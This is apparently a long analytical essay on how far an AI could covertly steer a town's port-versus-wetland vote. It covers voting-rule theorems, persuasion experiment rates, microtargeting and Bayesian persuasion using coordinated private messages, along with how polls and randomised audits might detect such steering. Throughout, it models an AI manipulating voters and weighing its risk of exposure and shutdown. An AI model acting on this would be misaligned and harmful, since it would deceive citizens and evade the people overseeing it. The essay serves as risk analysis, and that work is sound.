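A different voting rule might resist an AI better than majority rule does, but only up to a limit. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that if a rule for choosing between two options gives each an even chance, at least one of its n voters has an influence of order log n / n or more. A voter's influence is the probability that everyone else's votes leave the outcome to that voter. *Functions without influential coalitions* (Kahn and Kalai, 2013) describes what follows from applying the theorem repeatedly. The AI takes control of an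 influential voter, then finds another under the rule that remains for the other voters, and so on. Each step raises the port's chance of winning a little, and after on the order of n / log n steps the port is almost certain to win. For a million voters, n / log n is about 50,000 (with logarithms to base 2), though the theorem leaves a constant factor open. So under any such rule, the share of votes an AI must control shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

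Ajtai and Linial (1993) found a rule that comes fairly close to this limit. Coalitions much smaller than n / (log n)² can hardly change its result. In a huge electorate, this gives far more protection than majority rule. For a million voters, though, the formula gives about 2,500, again before a constant factor, which is close to the majority's 1,960. Under this rule, a voter who switches to the port can also sometimes make the port lose. Kahn and Kalai note that a standard conversion fixes this without weakening the rule, but that it's hard to see what the converted rule looks like, so a town is unlikely to adopt it.

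Some voting rules are much easier to steer toward one outcome than the other. Kahn and Kalai discuss one by Ben-Or and Linial that works roughly as follows. A million voters are divided into 62,500 groups of 16, and the port is approved if at least one group backs it unanimously. If everyone votes by coin toss, the port wins about 61% of the time. An AI can guarantee the port by controlling the 16 voters in one group. To protect the wetland, it would have to control one voter in each of about 60,800 groups to cut the port's chance to 2.5%.

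All these results are about yes-or-no votes. A town could also ask residents for a score out of 100 or a written answer, and use a formula to turn the answers into a yes-or-no decision. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, proved that however much each of n voters can express, a coalition of order n / √(log n) can still force one of the two outcomes almost every time. For a million voters that is about 224,000, ignoring the constant factor.

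The coalition can't necessarily choose which outcome it forces, though. In an example that Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani discuss, each of n voters picks a number from 0 to n − 1, and the port goes ahead only if nobody picks 0. With random picks, it goes ahead about 37% of the time. Any single voter can block it by picking 0, but an AI that wants the port and controls 5,000 of a million voters barely improves its chances, because the other 995,000 must also avoid picking 0. Similarly, a planning system in which any resident can lodge a fatal objection is very easy to steer towards doing nothing but hard to steer towards approval.

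With three or more options, the arithmetic for common voting rules is much like that for a majority. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) shows that under many of these rules, when people vote at random, the chance that some group of B of the n voters could change the winner grows in proportion to B/√n. If the vote is less evenly balanced, the group may have to be a fixed share of the electorate. Making the last-placed option win is harder than just changing the winner. With three options and a rule that awards points by rank, the chance grows with the square of B/√n. For 100 voters in a million, B/√n is a tenth and its square is a hundredth.

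### Why real electorates differ from the models

The coin-toss model makes voters look much easier to steer than they usually are. Its voters are what Mossel calls "completely uninformed", and their votes split almost evenly because nobody has a reason to prefer either side. If the other voters lean towards the wetland by 51% to 49%, an AI must control about 19,600 randomly chosen voters just to make the result a toss-up, which is ten times the number that nearly guarantees victory among coin-tossers.

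Real election results also vary more than coin tosses do. With an expected share of 50% and the 3 points of uncertainty assumed earlier, an AI would need to control about 105,000 of a million votes to win 97.5% of the time.

Past elections support the same conclusion. Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, examined nearly a century of elections to the US Congress and found that about one vote in 89,000 went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. By comparison, if 100,000 people voted by tossing coins, each would be pivotal about one time in 400.

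The theorems also assume powers the AI wouldn't have. They let it choose its coalition from the whole electorate and, under the more complicated rules, see everyone else's vote before casting the coalition's. Most importantly, they let it decide how its coalition votes. An AI that only talks to people can change the probability that they vote for the port, but it never learns for certain whether they did.

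### From votes to conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a 12.9-point effect straight after a conversation, of which 1.9 points remained 5 to 10 months later. Suppose, based on the first figure, that each conversation switched a vote with probability 0.129. The AI would then need 10,001 / 0.129, or about 77,500, conversations to switch enough votes to reverse the 51 to 49 result. If the probability were 0.019, based on the later figure, it would need about 526,000.

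However, a shift in attitudes may not change votes. A shift of 12.9 points could move every wetland voter from 20 to about 33 on a 100-point scale without changing any votes. Among people who start just below the midpoint, the same shift could change nearly every vote. Learning more may not change people's votes either. Macdonald (2026) reports a study in which people's understanding of where the parties stood improved by about 13 percentage points, but their party preference and voting intentions hardly moved.

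The election studies described earlier give rates that are closer to votes. In the table, they stand beside the two rates taken from attitudes.

| Source of the rate | Switches assumed per 100 conversations | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on policy ratings, immediately | 12.9 | 77,500 |
| AI for Carney in Canada | 5.0 | 200,000 |
| Campaign contact on ballot measures | 3.2 | 313,000 |
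| AI for Harris in the United States | 2.1 | 476,000 |
| AI's effect on policy ratings, after 5 to 10 months | 1.9 | 526,000 |
| Campaign contact late in a general election | 0.13 | 7.7 million |

Even the middle rows rest on assumptions that favor the AI. They count every vote gained as a switch, although some came from undecided people, and the AI figures rely on what people said they would do. The last row is impossible in an electorate of a million unless the AI talks to everyone several times and the effects add up. The estimates run from 8% of the electorate to more than 100%, and the right one depends mostly on the kind of vote. For a ballot measure like the port, 77,500 to 313,000 seems the most reasonable guess.

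Holding the conversations would be the easy part for an AI, because it can run many at the same time. At 14 minutes each, 77,500 conversations would take nine canvassers a year of full-time work.

Getting people to take part is harder. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes the cost of reaching voters in its simulations and estimates that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. At those prices, 10,001 switches would cost roughly $480,000 to $740,000, which is cheap for control of a city's budget. But the paper also finds that campaigns can expand their usual methods much more easily, because they have few ways to get many voters to talk to a chatbot.

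### Tailoring the argument

An AI could reduce the number of conversations it needs by fitting its argument to each listener, which campaigns call microtargeting. Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, used machine learning to decide which advertisement to show to which person. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, this method was on average at least 70% more persuasive than other ways of choosing them. But most of the advantage came from one of the two policies tested, and using more than one fact about each person didn't increase it.

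Language models then made it possible to write a new message for every voter. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. The messages persuaded people, but those that used personal data were no more persuasive overall than those that didn't.

One widely quoted number seems to contradict this. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher for GPT-4, equipped with facts about its opponent, than for human debaters, so the figure combines the advantage of having the data with the advantage of being GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites the experiment as comparing persuaders with and without personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the result correctly and sets it beside large studies in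 which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt.

The best evidence comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tried three ways to personalize the AI's arguments. They gave the model the listener's starting opinion and reasons for holding it, trained a model on conversations labelled with nine further facts such as age and party, and used the same data to help select the most persuasive reply. On average, personal data added 0.43 points to the effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any study. Raising the effect from 12.9 to 13.33 points in the calculation above would reduce the number of conversations needed from about 77,500 to about 75,000.

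The benefit may be this small because a conversation is already personal. A model with no data about its listener can still respond to whatever the listener says, so a profile adds little that the model wouldn't soon learn. This would also explain why tailoring seems to matter more for advertisements, which can't respond to anyone.

### Finding the people who will move

An AI could save far more effort by choosing whom to talk to than by choosing what to say. Suppose one voter in ten is persuadable and switches after 20% of conversations, and nobody else switches. An AI that talks to people at random gains two switches per 100 conversations, so it needs about 500,000 conversations to gain 10,000 switches. If it could recognise the persuadable tenth, it would need only 50,000 conversations. If just one in five of the people it picked were persuadable, it would need 250,000, half as many as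 when choosing at random.

It is fairly easy to find out which side someone is on. According to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), researchers had already shown that language models could infer political preferences from a single tweet. But knowing someone's preference isn't enough to tell how easily it would change.

Persuadability is hard to predict. A campaign can't observe it in one person, so it has to compare groups, and the differences between groups are small relative to the noise. To measure the effect on a yes-or-no vote with a standard error of 1.5 points, it needs about 4,400 voters of each type it wants to assess, half of them in a control group. Voters may also differ little in how persuadable they are. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49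 political advertisements on about 34,000 Americans and found that the effects varied little from one kind of person to another.

Campaigns do sometimes succeed, as in the 2016 case described earlier. An AI that talks to hundreds of thousands of people could run such experiments all the time. In the contest with expert persuaders, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable, and it was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. These results give only rough clues about who is persuadable, because they measure the AI's lead over humans rather than how far people moved, and people who already agree have less room to move. But an AI could use them from the start, since it can ask people what they think about an issue and how much they know about it.

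An AI may find persuadable voters without setting out to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users could be won over by manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. No one had told the models to look for vulnerable users, but treating those users differently earned more approval.

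In an electorate of a million, 2% is 20,000 people, of whom about 10,200 would be wetland voters. An AI would need to switch nearly all of those 10,200 to reverse a 51 to 49 result, but only a small fraction to reverse one like Florida's. Learning whom to target would also be harder in an election than it was in the experiment, where the users were played by language models that revealed their weakness in what they wrote and gave feedback immediately. Because ballots are secret, an AI could learn who had switched only from what people told it, and people may say they agree just to end a conversation.

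Targeting matters less if an AI can shift voters systematically, and more if it can reach only some of them or has little time.

### Campaign texts in 2026

American campaigns started using AI to text with voters on a noticeable scale in 2026. Usually a human writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that these agents can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about, and that some try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi of West Virginia uses them despite being "personally pretty against AI", the candidate told CBS News.

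The clearest case is an April election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court, in which a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to promote the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, to voters it had identified as undecided. The group told reporters that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reports that the effort produced more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. A response may be far from a conversation, since plenty of people reply to a political text only to stop further messages.

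Either way, fewer than one recipient in 100 answered. At that rate, texting a million voters would lead to about 9,100 conversations. If each conversation had a 0.129 probability of switching a vote, about 1,170 voters would switch, enough to overturn a lead of 2,300 votes. At a probability of 0.019, the AI could overturn a lead of about 340. Reaching 77,500 conversations by text alone would require texting 8.5 million people.

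Another vendor reports more engagement. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, whose company had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Santalucia said 5 to 10% of people reply, and 10 to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. If every text went to a different person, that would mean 125,000 to 250,000 replies and 12,500 to 50,000 long exchanges, so the company probably counts only the longer exchanges as "conversations". The Wisconsin group seems to have counted everyone who replied. Convos, the rival firm that supplied the Wisconsin chatbot, said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and with roughly 50 by July 2026.

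These numbers come from people who sell the product or paid for it, and they measure activity. Nobody has published a comparison with similar voters who received no texts, so the effect on votes is unknown. Taylor's margin was wide enough that 10,000 replies are unlikely to have decided the outcome. The number of campaigns using such tools is also unknown, partly because clients prefer to keep quiet about them.

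The texts may be more useful for finding voters than for persuading them. People who reply show that they are willing to talk, and they usually reveal something about what worries them. A campaign can then follow up with a call from a person or a different private message. Economic theory has results on when private messages work better than public ones. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that AI was a poor way to "rescue channels that people already hate".

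An AI that residents choose to consult wouldn't depend on a channel like texting to reach them. By the earlier estimate for the town, it could reverse a 51 to 49 result if half the voters used it.

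## Is a group harder to persuade than one person in theory?

The persuasion experiments measured how much people's views changed, whether or not they had good reason to change them. Economists have studied a case that looks much less promising for an AI, in which everyone it addresses is perfectly rational, knows what the AI wants, and knows exactly how it chooses what to reveal. The AI can't fool such people in the ordinary sense, but it can still steer them.

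Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out a theory of persuasion, called Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. A sender designs a test before learning the truth and promises to publish the result, whatever it is. The receiver knows the design and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking evidence into account. The sender can influence the receiver only by choosing which possibilities the test can distinguish.

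Suppose the mayor thinks the port has a 30% chance of benefiting the town, and will approve it at 50% or more. An honest study would win approval 30% of the time. The AI can do better with a study that always recommends a good port and also recommends a bad one three times in seven. The study recommends the port with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60%. Half of those recommendations are for good ports, so the mayor is right to follow them. The AI can't raise this probability further, because the mayor's possible beliefs after the study, weighted by their probabilities, must average 30%.

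### Three districts and one port

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, ask what happens when a group votes on the proposal. Their main example, adapted here to the town, has three voters, one each from districts A, B and C. The port will benefit one district and harm the other two, and each district is equally likely to benefit. The voter from the district that benefits gains 1.1, and the other two lose 1 each. If the voters reject the port, everyone stays at 0.

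With no information about which district would gain from the port, each voter expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 and votes no. If a study identified that district, voters in the other two would still vote no. A majority therefore rejects the port with or without this information.

Suppose first that the voter from A decides alone. The AI's best study always recommends the port when A is the winner, and sometimes when B or C is. If the probabilities of a recommendation in those two bad cases add up to s, A will follow the study as long as 1.1 − s is not negative, so s can be as high as 1.1. The AI then wins approval with probability

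(1 + 1.1)/3 = 70%,

and A exactly breaks even on average.

Under majority rule, the AI can use a study that names one district that won't gain, choosing at random between the two losers.

| Study's finding | A expects | B expects | C expects | Votes for the port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C won't gain | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1 | A and B |
| B won't gain | 0.05 | −1 | 0.05 | A and C |
| A won't gain | −1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | B and C |

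The two voters who could still win each have an even chance of doing so. Their expected gain is (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05, so they vote yes. The port passes every time, but which voters make up the majority depends on the finding.

Every finding is true, and everyone who votes yes is right to do so given what they know. But each voter is in the majority two times out of three and loses 1 the third time, for an average of −0.3. All three would be better off without the study. The AI is steering them, even though it is open about its method, because none of them would endorse the study in advance.

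If approval has to be unanimous, the AI can never get it. The winning district gains 1.1 and the other two lose 1 each, so the three payoffs always add up to −0.9. Whatever belief the voters share, their expected payoffs also add up to −0.9, so at least one of them expects to lose and votes no. The AI's chance of approval is 70% with one voter, 100% when it needs a majority of three, and 0% when it needs all three.

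A small change in the payoffs reverses this ranking. If the winner gained 0.9 instead of 1.1, an even chance of winning would be worth −0.05, and no public study could get two yes votes. The AI's chance of persuading A alone would fall from 70% to 63%, but its chance of persuading a majority would fall from 100% to zero. So the example proves that a group can be easier to persuade than one person, but not that groups usually are.

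Alonso and Câmara's general results are about whether a study can harm the people it is meant to persuade. A single rational decision-maker can't lose on average from a study they understand, since they could always ignore it. A unanimity rule gives every member of a group the same protection. Under any other rule, if approval takes k votes, the study makes at most k − 1 voters better off. With a simple majority, then, most voters gain nothing and may lose.

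That can happen even to voters who would all agree if they knew the truth, because a study can leave them with doubts that they weigh differently. If such voters also rank the possible states of the world in the same order, each of them does at least as well whenever more votes are required, because the persuader must then supply a more informative study. When voters' interests conflict, though, requiring more votes can also block proposals that many of them would gladly have approved.

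### Voters with some knowledge of their own

The voters in that model know only what they learn from the study. Residents of a real town would have other evidence. One might have a cousin at the docks, and another might have seen the shipyard's order book. Heese and Lauermann (2025), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study a large electorate in which each voter has a small, independent clue of this kind.

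In the town example, the port will either make or lose money. Most residents want it only if it will make money, though they differ in how sure they need to be. Partisans on both sides vote the same way whatever they learn. A modern version of Condorcet's jury theorem implies that, without an AI, a large electorate almost always chooses as if it knew the truth.

A message that everyone sees can't change this. Suppose a glowing public report would give the port 60% of the vote if it is going to pay and 55% if it isn't. A resident's vote matters only if everyone else's votes are tied, and a tie is far more likely when the port's expected share is 55%. Residents who consider this conclude that their vote would matter mostly when the port is a bad idea, so they become less willing to vote for it. Support falls until the port's expected lead if it will pay is as large as its expected deficit if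 it won't. The port then wins if it will pay and loses if it won't, despite the report.

Private messages also fail to steer the vote if the AI draws them independently. Each resident then has one more clue, and the vote pools these clues like the others.

### How correlated private messages can produce any result

Heese and Lauermann prove that a sender, such as the AI, can get any result it wants in some equilibrium if it coordinates its private messages. An equilibrium is a pattern of voting in which no voter would do better by voting differently. They construct the messages in their proof. The version below is for a town of 10,001 voters and an AI that wants the port to win whether or not the port would pay off.

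| The port will | Probability | What residents hear |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4,999 in 5,000 | Everyone hears "it will pay" |
| Pay | 1 in 5,000 | Almost everyone hears "no finding", but each resident has a 1 in 25 million chance of hearing "it will lose money" |
| Lose money | 4,999 in 5,000 | Everyone hears "it will lose money" |
| Lose money | 1 in 5,000 | Everyone hears "no finding" |

The AI announces these rules in advance. If the port will make money, residents nearly always hear that it will, believe it and vote yes. Their response to hearing that it will lose money is surprising.

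On its face, that message is almost certainly true. If both cases were equally likely to begin with, the odds in its favor are about 125 billion to one. But a resident's vote matters only in a tie. Suppose that everyone who hears the message votes for the port anyway, except for the partisans on the other side, and that the port gets 80% of the vote. A tie is then almost impossible. In the rare case where residents hear "no finding", they vote on their own clues and the result is closer, with perhaps 55% for the port. That makes a tie more likely by a factor of

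(0.55 × 0.45)⁵⁰⁰⁰ / (0.8 × 0.2)⁵⁰⁰⁰,

which is a number with more than 900 digits. It overwhelms the 125 billion. A resident who considers only the situations in which their vote would matter must conclude that they are one of the very few to have received a false message, and that the port will pay. They vote for it. Everyone else who heard the message reasons in the same way, so the port gets its 80%, as supposed. It wins easily even though every voter has been correctly told that it will lose money.

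With a similar design, the AI could make the port win the vote exactly when it would lose money. A large electorate helps the sender, but Heese and Lauermann also give an example in which only 11 voters choose the sender's preferred option 93% of the time.

This trick doesn't work on a single decision-maker. The mayor's decision always matters, so the mayor's beliefs after persuasion must, on average, equal the mayor's starting beliefs. Voters in a large electorate choose based on what they would believe if the vote were tied, and ties are so rare that the averaging rule hardly restricts those beliefs.

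A supermajority requirement doesn't help either. The same messages work whatever share of the vote the port needs, as long as neither side has enough partisans to decide the vote alone. This contradicts the advice that follows from Alonso and Câmara's model, where a higher threshold forces the persuader to reveal more. Unanimity would still stop the AI, since one wetland partisan could block the port.

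The two papers also seem to disagree about public messages, which give the persuader full control in the three-district example and no help in the large election, mostly because the voters differ in what they know independently. Whoever designs a study can move the whole vote if residents have no other information, but if thousands of them have clues of their own, their votes can correct for the study's slant. Conflicting interests also explain some of the difference. Heese and Lauermann cite work by Sourav Bhattacharya showing that when some voters want the opposite of what others want, a large electorate may fail to pool its clues even without a persuader. Independent knowledge therefore protects a town best when its residents broadly want the same thing.

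### Private messages to people who believe them

Few people choose how to vote by imagining an exact tie. If the residents in Heese and Lauermann's model simply believed what they heard, the messages would inform them correctly 4,999 times out of 5,000, and the AI's plan would fail.

Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, work one out for sincere voters, who vote for whichever option looks better to them, as if deciding alone. In their example, a committee of three needs two votes to approve a proposal. Like the mayor at the start of this section, each member sees a 30% chance that the proposal is good and will vote for it once that chance reaches 50%. None has any other information.

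With a public study, the three members always agree, so the AI's chance is 60%, the same as with the mayor. If it sends each member an independent private recommendation with the same error rate, its chance drops slightly, to 58%, because the false recommendations don't always reach two people at once. If it coordinates the messages, its chance rises to 75%. When the proposal is bad, the AI either recommends it to exactly two members, chosen at random, or to nobody. Each member still receives a false recommendation for only three in seven bad proposals, and so has reason to trust the recommendations, but the AI no longer sends false ones to a third member whose vote it doesn't need.

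The advantage is larger in a big electorate and depends on the voting rule. These figures follow from Kerman and colleagues' formula, applied to the same 30% starting belief.

| Who must approve | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| One person | 60% |
| More than half of a large electorate | 90% |
| Two thirds | 75% |
| Three quarters | 70% |
| Everyone | 60% |

In this model, a group is never harder to persuade than one of its members, and it is equally hard only when the decision must be unanimous. But the voters are identical, so the table doesn't account for any protection that comes from disagreement among them.

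The plan has a weakness if voters think strategically. A committee member who receives a recommendation knows that their vote is decisive if the proposal is bad but changes nothing if it is good, because all three members would then have received one. They should therefore vote no. Economists call this the swing voter's curse. The AI can avoid it by sending false recommendations to one more person than it needs, so that no single vote is decisive. In the committee of three, this removes the whole advantage, because the AI must then persuade everyone. With 101 voters, it lowers the AI's chance of success only from 89% to 88%.

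This repair is weaker than it sounds. Voters whose votes never affect the outcome have no reason either to follow a recommendation or to disobey it, so a slight moral qualm or mild social disapproval could be enough to deter them from voting for a doubtful proposal.

In *Pivotal Persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), people lose something personally by voting for the sender's option, and some lose more than others. Private messages again beat public ones, because the sender can rely more on people who lose little to support its option when it is the wrong choice. But if no voter deciding alone would approve the option without being persuaded, the sender can never be certain of success, because people who lose something with every yes vote need to expect it to do some good. In Heese and Lauermann's main model, by contrast, people lose nothing by casting a vote that doesn't affect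 the result, which lets the sender get its way almost every time.

### Telling opposite camps different truths

An AI may also need support from people who want opposite things. Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, shows how private messages can win that support. Suppose every possible plan for the town's waterfront lies on a line from −1 (restoring the whole wetland) to 1 (building the largest possible port), with the current arrangement at 0. One camp's ideal plan is at −0.2 and the other's is at 0.4, and each camp's dissatisfaction grows with the square of a plan's distance from its ideal. The AI's plan is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, and it needs both camps to approve.

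Public messages can't achieve this. A voter whose ideal is v expects to gain

2v × (the plan's average position) − (its average squared position)

by approving. For the gain to be positive, the plan's average position must be on the voter's own side of 0. If both camps have heard the same things, they expect the same average, and it can't be on both sides.

Now suppose the AI truthfully tells the wetland camp only whether the plan is between −0.4 and 0.2, and the port camp only whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8. When both answers are yes, the wetland camp expects a plan at −0.1 on average and the port camp expects one at 0.2, so each camp is just willing to approve. The plan passes whenever it is between −0.4 and 0.2, which happens 30% of the time.

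By the same calculation, the AI could win over a single principal from the wetland camp about 35% of the time, and one from the port camp about 68%. Needing both camps makes the AI's job harder here, but private messages raise its chance of success from zero to nearly the 35% it would have with the wetland principal alone.

Polarisation, in the sense of people wanting a bigger change, helps the AI a little. If the port camp's ideal moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the chance of success rises from 30% to 34%, because people who are less happy with the current arrangement will accept a wider range of alternatives. It wouldn't help the AI with partisans whom no information can move. The AI also can't win if every group large enough to approve the plan includes someone who wants things to stay exactly as they are.

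The messages also have to be verifiable. Titova notes that assurances alone couldn't swing an election like this one, so a chatbot that told each camp "you'll like this plan" would fail. It would have to show each camp real evidence, such as a different page of the engineering report.

### What the persuader needs

In all these models, voters already know that the sender has an interest in the result and allow for it, so a warning about the AI's motives would change nothing, although it helped in the AI literacy experiment. In Heese and Lauermann's model, the sender's strategy works only if voters know it, because voters who don't know that messages are occasionally false have no reason to doubt a true one.

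A more serious objection is that most of these results show only that the AI can succeed. Heese and Lauermann prove that the messages that let it win also allow an equilibrium in which the electorate chooses correctly. They argue that the bad equilibrium, where the AI wins, is in some ways more natural. In it, a voter who hears "it will lose money" need only ask what the message would mean in the rare case, whereas in the good equilibrium the right vote depends on how preferences are spread across the whole electorate. And if voters expect everyone else to vote sincerely, their best response is close to their vote in the bad equilibrium. These arguments are reasonable but don't establish how real people would vote.

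In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova (2021) also finds a range of equilibria. In the worst one for the sender, voters act as if they were fully informed. They might do this by treating any vague message as a sign of bad news, so the AI would gain nothing by being vague.

The models of Alonso and Câmara and of Kerman and colleagues also require the sender to keep its promise. An AI that wanted the port would be tempted to run the study it had announced and then change an unwelcome result. Heese and Lauermann's sender needs only a small chance of being bound by its announcement, and can otherwise send whatever it likes. In the town of 10,001 voters, a chance slightly above one in 5,000 would be enough, because in all but the rare case the AI already wants to send the messages its announced rules require. Titova's sender needs no commitment, because its evidence can be checked.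 Alonso and Câmara suggest that the sender could instead show the facts to an endorser whose known views lie between the sender's and the voters', and let the endorser say who should vote yes.

Voters have a commitment problem too. They could protect themselves by vowing to reject any proposal without a fully informative study. But if a favourable study were only fairly informative, a majority would still want to approve the proposal, and the persuader knows this. Alonso and Câmara point out that a voting rule is easier to fix in advance than a standard for how informative a study must be.

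What the sender must know about voters also varies. In the three-district example, it has to know who gains in which case, and Titova's challenger has to know each camp's ideal. Heese and Lauermann's sender doesn't need to know individual voters' preferences or clues. In an earlier version of their paper, the sender doesn't know the truth for certain, and in a simple case it needs only evidence at least as good as two voters' clues combined.

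Heese and Lauermann report an example with 199 voters in which the sender almost always succeeds even though 40% vote sincerely, without thinking about ties. The other 60% reason about ties perfectly, which seems far too many for a public referendum, though perhaps not for a board of directors. Kerman and colleagues' plan for sincere voters looks like the more realistic threat to a town.

Each of these models has only one persuader, but the strongest defence in this literature is having rival persuaders. Titova reviews work on election campaigns in which two equally placed candidates can both produce verifiable evidence. All the evidence usually comes out, because whatever one candidate wants to hide helps the other. In the town, the wetland campaign would want to show its own supporters the page of the report that the AI had shown only to the port camp, but it would need to have the page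 and be able to reach those supporters.

### Persuading groups in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments partly show whether people behave as the theory predicts. In *Persuading an audience*, Ziegler (2023) had pairs of participants decide whether to invest in a project without knowing if it was good. A sender that did know recommended for or against investing, under rules the participants had seen. When the theory predicted that participants would follow every recommendation, they followed 78 to 90% of them. The rate fell to 66% when the sender recommended bad projects so often that the theory no longer predicted this. Participants therefore took the sender's strategy into account, but they responded to it less sharply than a perfectly rational person would.

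In a version of the game where investing paid less if the other person also invested, private recommendations should in theory have worked better than public ones, but public ones worked just as well. Participants reacted more erratically to private messages, probably because each had to guess what the other had heard. They also invested less after a private recommendation had misled them, but not after a public one had misled both players. Ziegler suggests that people dislike being singled out for bad advice. If so, a persuader that sends people different private messages may lose their trust faster than it would in the models.

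In a second experiment, human participants took the sender's role. The median sender chose the rules that are theoretically best for the sender, which leave the receivers with nothing to gain from following the advice, so exploiting an audience in this way evidently doesn't require superhuman skill.

van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, in *Microtargeting and voters’ unawareness*, come closer to an election. An interest group that knew the truth sent messages to a majority and a minority of voters with opposing interests, and it was free to lie. Telling voters whose side the group was on helped them make better decisions, whether the messages were public or private. But only disclosure combined with a ban on private messages reduced the group's influence. A ban without disclosure could even lead to worse decisions when the group was likely to favour the efficient outcome.

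Neither experiment tests the theorems about voting rules. Ziegler's participants were investing, and van Gils and colleagues paid each voter according to their own choice without adding up the votes, so nobody had to consider whether their vote would decide the outcome. Heese and Lauermann mention an experiment by Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017) on majority decisions, which found public messages effective. That is a reason not to rely on the result that a large electorate can see through such messages, since that result assumes people weigh their own clues correctly.

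## Who would notice that the decision had been steered?

If an AI shows wetland supporters one page of the engineering report and port supporters another, no resident has anything to object to, because both pages are genuine. Someone would have to compare the conversations to notice that the two groups were shown different pages, and usually only the company that runs the AI has them all. A mayor who decides alone can keep a record of every conversation and give them all to an auditor the same day.

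A voting public includes journalists, researchers and whichever side lost the vote, all of whom have reasons to look for steering. Fewer people have a reason to go through a mayor's chats with an AI, and a mayor who has come to like the port sees no need to check them.

### What polls can pick up

Suppose the wetland leads by 51% to 49% and the AI reverses the result by switching just over one voter in 100. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the town compares a poll from before the AI's campaign with one from after it, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points, because both polls have errors. The comparison would flag a real one-point shift about 7% of the time, hardly more often than the 5% of the time it would flag a shift when there was none.

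Bigger polls would help, but opinion moves for many reasons during a campaign. To show that the AI was responsible, researchers would have to decide at random who talks to it and then compare how the two groups vote. Say they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real effect. In a close vote, each group then needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

people, where d is the difference in vote share between the groups.

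| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

The 2025 persuasion experiments had 42,357 participants, just over half the number the one-point test requires. A test for a margin like Florida's in 2000 would need more than a billion people in each group.

Auditors can detect steering much more easily if they know who used the AI. A one-point shift in the whole vote may come from a ten-point shift among the tenth of voters who talked to it, and a trial limited to such voters needs only 390 people in each group. But auditors would have to run the trial while the AI was still steering, because they can't randomly assign conversations that have already happened. The AI might also not steer the participants. The models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained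 on simulated feedback manipulated only the users who were susceptible to manipulation.

### Many chances of exposure

Each person the AI talks to might also expose it. By the earlier estimate, reversing a 51 to 49 result could take 77,500 conversations. If each conversation independently has a one in 100,000 chance of exposing the AI, the chance that at least one does is 54%.

In the port example at the start, if the town would switch off the AI on discovering the steering, the AI should give up once its chance of exposure passes about 34%. A campaign of 77,500 conversations reaches that level even if each conversation has only a 1 in 186,000 chance of exposing the AI. If the AI could gain as much from one conversation with the mayor, that conversation would need a 34% chance of exposing the AI to deter it.

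The calculation probably overestimates the public's chance of noticing. One resident's complaint about a slanted answer proves little, and people who each notice something odd may never tell one another. The chances also aren't really independent, since a method subtle enough to get past one attentive person will probably get past the next.

A secret experiment on Reddit gives some idea of how much people notice. From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor,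 according to a post by the forum's moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

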